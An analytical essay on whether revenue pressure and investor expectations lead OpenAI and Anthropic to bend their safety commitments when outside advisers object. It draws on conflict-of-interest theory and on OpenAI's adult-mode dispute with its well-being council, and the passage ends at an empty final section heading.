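# Whether commercial incentives distort AI developers' safety commitments when outside safety advisers object

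## Who advises AI developers on safety, and who pays for the models

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), regularly ask outsiders for help with safety. Psychologists advise them on how a chatbot should respond to a person in distress, and testing organisations check new models for dangerous abilities, often before their public release. The companies depend on selling these models, and they have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars that only future sales can cover. When an outside adviser objects to a release, the company therefore has a financial reason to go ahead, and critics charge that companies tend to put the money first. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how much power advisers have and how much a company stands to lose by listening to them.

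### The outside advisers and their powers

A safety partner is any person or group outside an AI developer that the developer has asked for advice, testing or research on safety. The loosest arrangement is an advisory council, a standing group of experts whose advice does not bind the company. OpenAI set up one such council, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in October 2025.

Outside evaluators do more hands-on work, testing a developer's models or reviewing its safety claims. Apollo Research in London, for example, looks for signs that a model will deceive the people using it. Contracts govern much of this work, and their terms can be hard on the developer too. Some of Anthropic's agreements with evaluators expose the company to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). An embedded assessor is an outside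 evaluator with continuing access inside the company, similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given such access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR had tested models from the outside for years before that, so the same organisation can do both kinds of work.

Governments fund their own testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which examines models from the leading developers, often before release and with the developer's consent. University researchers who work with developers tend to study how the models affect people. In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which nearly a thousand people used ChatGPT daily while researchers tracked their loneliness and their emotional dependence on it.

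Business partners differ from other safety advisers because they also buy from the developer, sell to it or own part of it. Microsoft is both a large shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier to it. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending that year went to Microsoft. The two companies also created a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of their most capable models.

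A safety partner's powers matter more than what kind of body it is. The weakest is the right to be consulted, which obliges the company to ask for advice but leaves it free to ignore the answer. Access to evidence is more valuable, because an adviser who has the test results, or has spent two weeks with the unreleased model, knows far more than one who has only heard the product described in a meeting. Next is the power to tell the public about a problem even if the company objects. A partner with the power to delay can hold up a release for a set time or until the company answers a question, and a partner with a veto can prevent the release.

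Most safety partners hold only the first two or three of these powers. An advisory council normally has the right to be consulted and sees the evidence the company chooses to show it. Evaluators and university researchers see much more and often publish, though the developer may first check the text for confidential material. Hardly anyone outside a developer has the right to delay a release. The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI came closest to having a veto, but representatives of the two companies sat on it.

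The ranking is rough. A right to publish before launch may well have more effect than a right to delay the launch by a week, because customers and regulators can act on what they read. A government institute also has the state's backing, even where its formal powers are weak.

### What the companies have promised

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test a model, consult others about it, or delay or withhold its release under stated conditions. These promises vary widely in what would count as breaking them.

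Some safety commitments are promises to consult. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the growing risks of its models, Anthropic promised to seek input from outside experts when it assessed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. A developer keeps a promise like this by asking for advice, even if it rejects everything the experts say.

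The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to a procedure. OpenAI tests its models for particular dangerous abilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the planned safeguards, and the group makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI can keep this commitment and still release a model that its reviewers disliked, as long as it completes every step.

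Only a promise to stop at a stated threshold commits the company to an outcome. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, the companies set those thresholds themselves, and for the most part they also judge whether a model has crossed one.

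Some safety thresholds add duties but let work continue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet one such threshold, its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means the company's models may soon speed up its research so much that extra safety rules apply.

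Other promises sound like stopping rules but set no threshold. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and not to bend to business or political pressure (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). The test is the company's own confidence, and Anthropic has been fairly open about how much depends on it. It told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will spot every capability it ought to restrict (summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). An outside adviser's objection is one consideration in such a judgement.

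### Where the money comes from

Two kinds of commercial incentive bear on these judgements. Revenue pressure is the income a company expects to gain by releasing something or lose by delaying it. Investor expectations are what current and prospective owners want from the company, which is growth and returns but also limits on risk. Both have grown very quickly at OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI is still private, so its financial figures reach the public through leaks and briefings. The journalist Zitron (2026) first reported its audited 2025 accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, and the 2025 operating loss was $20.92 billion, according to Jacobs's account of the same documents. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $10 billion,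 nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

OpenAI has payment obligations of about $750 billion up to 2030. The calculation in onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) starts from expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and assumes that this triples to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue then grew by 40% a year, OpenAI would take in $746 billion from 2027 through 2030, roughly the sum it owes, but it also has to pay salaries and many other expenses. It holds about $130 billion in liquid funds. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) takes the $750 billion figure from the Wall Street Journal, which also reported an estimate that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied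 by twelve, so it changes faster than a full year's accounts.

Anthropic's finances are much better documented, because a company must publish a prospectus before it can sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Franzen reports from the filing that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025. Operating expenses of about $17 billion left an operating loss of $693 million, but the net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion.

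The gap is nearly all accounting. Anthropic had raised part of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion on such a note, and the company's value then climbs until the shares would be worth $5 billion. The accounts now carry a liability of $5 billion, and the additional $4 billion counts as a loss, although the company has paid out no cash and the loss arises because investors value it more highly. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss. Other financial instruments added non-cash charges of $8.72 billion, and small gains elsewhere account for the difference. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. The operating result and the cash flow are the relevant numbers for judging what a company can afford to delay,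 not the $80.7 billion.

A week later Anthropic amended the prospectus to add the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose to $17 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs considerably more than capacity under multi-year contracts. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. The price difference is one reason to sign long contracts, and Anthropic has signed many. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. Around $447.5 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion within twelve months of September 2026, according to CNN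 Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

Anthropic listed on November 19, selling its shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the sale and a private placement to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised more than $107 billion, a small part of which went to the founders. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting stock options and the like, and that its annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. Buyers therefore paid more than eighteen times annualised revenue for a company that had just reported an operating loss. They paid that much because they expected growth, even though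 the company's voting structure gives ordinary shareholders little control.

OpenAI has postponed its own public listing. It filed confidentially in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year. He told Fortune that the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety concerns seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about future fears than present problems, when investors had put more than $180 billion into the company and had no exit in sight. Altman later gave reporters a more specific reason, saying that Wall Street investors' short-term expectations could clash with slowdowns made for safety, though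 he thought that waiting too long to list could also do harm (Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*). Even as a private company, OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion from investors who also expect growth.

### Why a delayed release is expensive

Business customers who pay by usage supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and many of their contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted by the Wall Street Journal and reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. A deal with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expected by December 2026 (Hindustan Times,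 *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

Committing to computing power in advance makes it more expensive to delay a model's release. A hypothetical new model would bring in $1 billion a month and need $400 million of computing power a month to serve its users. If the company buys computing power as it goes, a month's delay loses $1 billion of income but saves $400 million, for a net cost of $600 million. If the company has already committed to paying for the computing power, the delay saves nothing and costs the full $1 billion. The cost is higher still if customers move to a competitor in the meantime and stay there.

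Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within twelve months, or about $5.8 billion a month, while its revenue in the third quarter averaged a little under $5.7 billion a month. Sales have risen since, but the company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Franzen notes that it also warned that missing certain payments could trigger defaults under other agreements.

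Several things limit the financial harm of delaying a new model. Older models keep earning revenue in the meantime. The computing power set aside for the new model can serve existing customers or go into research, and little of it should sit idle, since Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would sell it. By Nolan's figures, the company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it received the proceeds of its listing. A delay of some weeks would slow its growth and perhaps lose it some customers, but would hardly threaten its survival. The effect on OpenAI is harder to estimate because, without a public prospectus, outsiders know roughly how much the company owes but very little about which payments it could postpone.

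## What it means for money to distort a safety commitment

A company that would lose $1 billion by waiting a month has a motive to release its product now, but that motive may not affect its decision. Its managers may go ahead because they think their advisers are wrong. People in medicine have struggled with the same problem since the 1980s, because drug companies have financial ties to many of the doctors who test and prescribe their products. The terms that came out of that debate work fairly well for AI.

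### Conflict of interest and distortion

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished between primary and secondary interests. A primary interest is the purpose a professional's judgement ought to serve, such as the welfare of patients. A secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, usually money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to have too much influence on judgements about the primary one.

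There is usually nothing wrong with the secondary interest. Thompson (2009) explained in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that conflict-of-interest rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts people more. A conflict of interest is only a risk, so a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict even if she prescribes perfectly. If the shares do change what she prescribes, that is worse than a conflict, and Thompson called it "the victory of the wrong interest".

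The financial accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic are enough to establish that the companies have a conflict of interest whenever they judge the safety of their own models. The claim that money has distorted a particular judgement needs further evidence.

Thompson considered a conflict of interest more severe when the gain is large compared with the usual income or budget, when the decision leaves much discretion, and when nobody independent reviews it. The large AI developers do poorly on all three criteria. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for instance, the chief executive and one designated member of staff make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to release. The board must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

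### Why the promise matters

The medical account needs one adjustment to fit a company. A doctor's profession makes the patient's welfare primary, but a company exists partly to make money, and revenue is a good reason in most of its decisions.

Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and carries a 3% chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $600 million, so a simple cost-benefit calculation favours release. If the product would earn only $500 million, the same calculation favours withholding it. The developer hasn't cheated in either case, because revenue is part of a cost-benefit calculation.

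Now suppose the company has promised not to release anything with more than a 1% chance of such an accident. Under that promise, it can't release a product that exceeds the limit, whether the product would earn $500 million or $1 billion. By making the promise, the company made safety the primary interest in this decision and gave up its right to consider the income.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought promises generally work like this. In his example, Colin promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education purely on the son's interests. If a private school would suit the boy better, Colin should choose it, even if his other reasons would otherwise have led him to choose a public one. Those reasons still exist, but he may no longer act on them. Raz used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason that rules out acting on other reasons.

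Philosophers disagree about how far a promise excludes other considerations. Owens, in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, accepts that a binding promise makes sense of leaving some contrary considerations out of deliberation, but not all of them. A company that broke its 1% limit to help stop an epidemic would have a defence that a company that broke it because it was short of cash would not. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. If he is right, a promise may just be a very weighty ordinary reason. The charge of distortion would still stand, because it depends on what the company told the public it would leave out.

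People make promises of this kind so that others can rely on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Raz thought this was why the power to bind oneself is valuable. The entry also quotes Thomas Hobbes, who thought words were too weak to restrain ambition and avarice unless people feared some power that could punish them. AI developers' safety commitments are largely voluntary, so Hobbes's worry applies to them.

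### The counterfactual test

Money distorts a safety commitment when it influences a judgement or rule that, under the commitment, should depend only on safety evidence. The test is whether the company would have decided differently on the same evidence if much less money had been at stake. If it would have released the product even if it were worth almost nothing, the advisers' objection failed for some other reason, good or bad. An override, meaning a decision to go ahead despite a partner's objection, is therefore not automatically distortion.

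The imagined sum should be small but not zero, because a company with nothing to gain from a product would have little reason to release it.

It also helps to apply the test to each step of the decision, because money can distort a step without changing the outcome. If commercial incentives lead a company to lower its risk estimate from 3% to 2% when the limit is 1%, the company still withholds the product. If the original estimate had been closer to the limit, the same incentives could have led the company to release it.

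Holding the evidence fixed can hide a distortion, because money also affects what evidence there is. If a company cuts a six-week trial to two weeks to meet a launch date, and the short trial finds no problem, releasing the product looks reasonable given that result. The decision to examine is the earlier one to shorten the trial, because that is where the distortion occurred.

### Three ways past a 1% limit

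Suppose a company promises not to release a model if the chance of serious harm exceeds 1%, and its outside advisers put the chance at 3%. Other industries use numerical limits like this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation standard under which the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers have mostly defined their limits by what a model can do, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. The example is simpler than real policies, but each way of getting past the limit has a real counterpart.

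The company's own estimate might fall to 0.8%. If it fell because staff found a mistake in the advisers' method, this is ordinary disagreement. But such estimates depend on many small judgements. Suppose the advisers reached 3% by multiplying a 30% chance that someone attempts a serious misuse, a 50% chance that the safeguards fail and a 20% chance that the attempt then succeeds. If the company uses 20%, 33% and 12% instead, it gets 0.8%, and none of the three changes is outrageous on its own. The estimate is distorted if the company chose the lower figures because the launch was worth so much.

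Outsiders cannot tell the honest correction from the distorted one, and both look like compliance. The public may never hear about the 3%, and under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), compliance depends on the company's own estimate.

A company that accepts the 3% could instead raise its limit to 4%. It may have good reasons for that too, such as new research showing that the harm would be milder than people feared when the company set the limit. The change is a distortion if the company would have left the limit at 1% for a less valuable product. If the company publishes its policy, outsiders are more likely to notice the change, because they can compare the old and new versions and check the date. But the revised policy will come with reasons, which a company can nearly always find.

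In the remaining case, the company admits that the risk is 3% and the limit 1%, and releases the model anyway. Money may well be why it did so, but money changed neither the estimate nor the rule, so this is an open breach of the promise rather than a distortion of it. This case looks the worst from outside, but it leaves the public much better informed than a distortion would. Everyone can see how large the risk is and who chose to accept it, whereas after a distortion people go on believing that the company kept its word.

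Blocking one of these routes can increase the pressure on another. Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company more reason to produce a low risk estimate.

Anthropic has described this problem in its own policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. One of its justifications was that, as in the example, the prospect of costly safeguards, or even a pause, gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

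It is hard to say whether money distorted this change of rule. Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. If Anthropic fell behind, it would lose influence on safety, but it would also lose customers. Applying the counterfactual test would mean imagining a pause that damaged the company's safety research but not its revenue, and it is not obvious what such a pause would look like.

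*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and an escape clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They preferred an honest revision to a promise Anthropic would not keep.

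Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, it explains whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks. Its own revenue is not supposed to count as one of those benefits. But "benefits to the world" is defined much less precisely than a threshold, so it would be harder to show that money had inflated the estimate.

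### Hard cases

Advisers can be wrong. If they estimate a risk at 3% and the true risk is 0.5%, a company that overrules them has made the right decision, and if it did so because it understood the evidence better, there is no distortion. But if commercial pressure would have led the company to an estimate of 0.8% whatever the evidence, then money distorted its judgement. In that case it was right by luck, and the good outcome doesn't show that its next decision will turn out well.

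Advisers may also ignore the benefits to users. A chatbot that harms a few people may comfort many more, and a panel that has only been asked about harm will not weigh one against the other. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which both sides have a claim to be primary. Users' welfare has such a claim. A company that exceeded its own safety limit purely for users' sake would still have broken its promise, but not because of money. In practice the two motives are hard to separate, because people pay for what benefits them. If a company cited the benefits to users only when the product was profitable, that would suggest money was the motive.

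A company may have commercial reasons to delay a new model, such as having too few chips to serve it or an old model that is still selling well. Such a delay doesn't weaken a promise to withhold dangerous models, because that promise doesn't require the company to release safe ones. But if the company tells the public that it waited for safety, it misstates its reasons, and observers who credit the advisers with the delay will overestimate their influence.

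A company that promised to consult outside experts and didn't has broken its promise, whatever the experts would have said. If it skipped the consultation because an unwelcome answer might have delayed a valuable launch, money also affected its decision about what evidence to gather. A company that neither consulted experts nor promised to may be reckless, but it has no such commitment for money to distort.

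Promises to listen to advisers are the most awkward case because they are so common. A company can keep such a promise even if it rejects the advice purely because of the cost. OpenAI was in roughly this position when its well-being council advised it on "adult mode", a setting for erotic conversations in ChatGPT. Critics can reasonably call the promise too weak or the decision bad, but they can accuse the company of distorting its commitment only if it had already decided and consulted for show, or if it had promised more than consultation.

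### The argument, premise by premise

The general charge against the companies goes like this:

1. Releasing a product earns the company more than holding it back.
2. The safety partner who objects cannot block the release.
3. The decision-makers' estimates or rules respond to the money.
4. Therefore, safety commitments weaken when they cost the most to keep.

Much of the support for the claim that release pays is that people other than the developer often bear the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. For example, a developer keeps the subscription fee even when a customer uses its image generator to harm a stranger by making intimate pictures of them.

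The best objection is that unsafe products can lose money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses that build products on it. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the supplier's position when they sell to other businesses. The paper doesn't establish how large either effect is in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly points out that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects need to be established in each setting. For a particular release, the most useful document would be the company's own forecast, including the lawsuits and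 lost customers it expected. If the forecast showed that waiting was cheaper, the argument that money distorted the company's safety commitment would fail.

The second premise is true of most partners' formal powers, but partners also have informal influence. An adviser can resign or talk to a journalist, and a company that expects this may change the product before anyone objects in public. Governments have more leverage. The UK government announced in 2024 that the companies signing the Seoul commitments would take input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, when defining their thresholds. Successful pressure also tends to leave no public trace, because a product that a company quietly drops never becomes a scandal, so the known disputes probably make partners look weaker than they are. Contracts would show a partner's formal powers. Comparing successive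 drafts of a product plan with the dates of the partner's comments would show its informal influence.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, that the money influences the estimates or the rules. Decision-makers may simply believe their own estimates. They may also have reason to discount their advisers, who could be blamed if a product hurts someone but get little credit if it goes well. That gives the advisers a secondary interest of their own in being cautious.

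Thompson thought it virtually impossible for outsiders to tell whether a secondary interest had motivated a particular decision, partly because the people deciding are not always fully aware of their own motives. He therefore wanted rules that restrict conflicts of interest in general, without inquiry into individual cases. The National Academies consider the motives of institutions even more opaque than those of individuals. A chief executive's sincere denial and the size of the company's revenue are therefore both weak evidence of whether money influenced a decision. Experiments have found that auditors report differently depending on who pays them, which makes it plausible that money distorts judgment but doesn't show that it has done so at any particular company.

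Timing can help show whether money influenced a company's risk estimate. If the estimate fell from 3% to 0.8% in the week after the sales forecast doubled, without any new test results, the honest explanations become hard to believe. Internal documents are better evidence, particularly if they record an estimate made before anyone knew what the product would earn, or a request to get the estimate under the limit.

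Comparing these disputes with ones in which little money was at stake comes closest to the counterfactual test. Suppose companies went ahead in 60 of 100 disputes over valuable products, and in 20 of 100 disputes over minor products where the evidence and promises were similar. If the two groups are comparable, only about 20 of the valuable products would have been released had little money been at stake, so money made the difference in at least 40 of the 60 releases. The figures don't show which 40, and some of those may be open breaches rather than distortions, so they would support the general charge much better than an accusation against any one company. In AI, nobody has close to 200 comparable disputes to study.

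Even if all three premises are true, companies may revise their estimates and rules for reasons other than money. The models that earn the most are usually the most capable, and the most capable models are also the hardest to assess. Companies would therefore make revisions most often when the most money was at stake, even if nobody considered revenue. Ruling this out would require cases in which the expected revenue changed but the difficulty of the judgement did not, such as a single model whose expected revenue rose between two safety reviews.

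Anthropic's record fits both explanations. In May 2025 it activated safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that the models had crossed the relevant threshold. It later said that it had done so at reasonable cost. The stricter safeguards planned for more capable models would have cost far more, and the company gave up its unilateral commitment to them before they were due. This pattern fits the argument. But the company had also never fully defined the stricter safeguards and might have been unable to achieve them alone, so it might have withdrawn the commitment even with much less money at stake.

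## OpenAI's adult mode and its well-being council

OpenAI banned erotica before ChatGPT existed. In early 2021 its executives noticed that much of the traffic from one business customer, a text game called AI Dungeon, was sexual, and that the game sometimes steered players into violent scenes they had not asked for. OpenAI removed the game from its platform and wrote the ban into its content policies late that year. One former employee recalled that staff "didn't want to be just an erotica company". This history comes from *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a March 2026 Wall Street Journal story that relied heavily on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

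From mid-2024 OpenAI said it was exploring how to relax the ban to allow such material in "age-appropriate contexts". That year a group of employees and executives suggested several porn-related products. Colleagues replied that OpenAI was already struggling to protect its users' mental health, and the ideas came to nothing.

In August 2025 the podcaster Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman to name a decision that had been good for the world but bad for winning the AI race. Altman said that OpenAI could do many things to "juice growth or revenue" that would conflict with its users' long-term interests. Pressed for an example, he said, "we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* revisited the interview two months later, after Altman had announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica. An animated avatar and written erotica are different products,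 so he could consistently refuse one and allow the other. But he clearly knew that sexual content would keep people using ChatGPT for longer.

### October 2025

OpenAI introduced its well-being council on October 14, 2025. The members were mostly academics who study psychology, child development or the effects of technology on mental health. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI said they would "advise us, pose questions" and help the company work out what a healthy relationship with AI is at different ages. The company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The council began with eight members, but a June 2026 copy of the page lists six and gives no reason for the change.

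Later the same day, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not warned his staff, and some were frustrated that the post came hours after the council's introduction. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said the remark was unplanned and surprised the company's press team. If so, it seems very unlikely that anyone had asked the council about it first. However, OpenAI had informally consulted many of the members earlier in the year, and the general subject may have come up then.

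Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that when critics objected, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the policy to the age ratings on films, and OpenAI set new limits for teenagers at the same time. Some employees also worried that a ban on erotica rested on the same reasoning that people had once used to suppress other taboo subjects, including LGBT content.

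This is a reasonable case for letting adults read what they like, but it depends on being able to tell adults from children. The comparison with films is also imperfect, because a chatbot can answer the user and remember what they said last week.

The plan was also commercially attractive. According to the Journal, Altman suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue. He announced the plan amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. OpenAI was losing a great deal of money and its technical lead was shrinking. Fortune (2025) pointed out that other companies had already tried to profit from sexualised AI, and that the early entrants had run into legal trouble and abuse.

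### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that month that it would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 because OpenAI wanted to improve its age prediction first (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*).

In early January OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, who had opposed adult mode. She had been on leave before OpenAI fired her. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in February. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that she called the allegation "absolutely false". The company also denied that her dismissal was related to her opposition to adult mode, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't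 getting spicier*.

Public evidence doesn't establish which account is true. The timing looks bad for OpenAI because an internal critic lost her job in the same month that the company told outside critics it was going ahead. But a company can dismiss a critic for an unrelated reason, and outsiders have seen neither the complaint nor the investigation. If OpenAI did punish her for objecting, it gave other employees good reason to keep quiet, which would have weakened its own evidence about the product.

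### The council's objection

The council met OpenAI's representatives in January for an update on adult mode. Members, who had already expressed strong reservations, learned that the company intended to proceed anyway. The Journal's sources described the members as unanimous and furious.

The council's main objections were that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in an unhealthy way and that minors would find ways to have them. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Journal relied on unnamed sources for this remark and for its account of the council's unanimity and anger.

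The worry about dependence had some basis in known cases. DT Next's *Moral hazard* describes a 35-year-old man who ended his life after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he had called his "beloved". In Florida, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024 after falling in love with a chatbot made by another company, Character.AI. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that the chatbot had prompted him to do it, and the company settled. These cases show that intense attachment can accompany terrible harm, but not how often erotica would produce such an attachment, or whether the attachment or an existing illness caused the harm.

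Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's models, responded to Altman's announcement by distinguishing erotica from romantic relationships with AI. She wrote that the relationships worried her more because they could leave users vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. An adult who asks for a racy short story may be in little danger, but a chatbot that writes one every night for months as the user's romantic partner comes much closer to what the council feared. It would be difficult to permit the stories and reliably prevent the relationships.

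OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but no erotic images, audio or video, and a spokeswoman described the permitted content as smut rather than pornography. She said the company trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need relationships in the real world. OpenAI had also planned how to monitor the long-term effects, good and bad. Its staff still listed compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of offline relationships among the risks. The Journal saw that list in internal documents, which makes it better evidence than an anonymous recollection.

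### What the age-check figures mean

OpenAI relied on software that estimates a person's age from how they use ChatGPT. The Journal's sources said that the software at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million users a week were under 18. At that rate, the software would classify about 12 million minors as adults if it judged all of them.

The software would wrongly admit at most 12 million minors a week, and fewer would have erotic conversations, because many teenagers with access would never use it. Others give their real age when they register, so a wrong guess by the software would not matter. SMARTmania's *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé* reports that since August 2026 anyone who enters an age from 13 to 17 has gone straight into a restricted version. If half of the 100 million gave their real age, and one in ten of those the software misjudged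 among the rest tried adult mode, that would be 600,000 minors a week (50 million × 0.12 × 0.1). Both fractions are invented, but they show that exposure could be far below 12 million and still involve a great many children.

The error rate also came from testing, and OpenAI might have reduced it before launch. Even at 1%, the upper bound would be a million minors. The calculation covers only the software's mistakes within one week. It leaves out teenagers who borrow a parent's account, and the total number of different minors admitted over several months could be higher.

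OpenAI replied that its software performed about as well as the rest of the industry's and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that the error rate was acceptable for this product. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* concluded from the 12% figure that the council's fears about minors were well founded.

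The company could catch more minors by treating doubtful cases as under 18, but this would inconvenience adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so roughly 800 million were adults. If a stricter setting misjudged 5% of those, 40 million adults would lose access until they proved their age. OpenAI sends such people to a verification service that asks for a selfie, an identity document or both, and some would presumably give up. The choice of setting is therefore partly commercial, and outsiders have little way to check it. Channel 24's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения* reports an expert's complaint from August 2026 that OpenAI had never published how often its software mistakes minors for adults, or adults for minors.

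### From delay to indefinite hold

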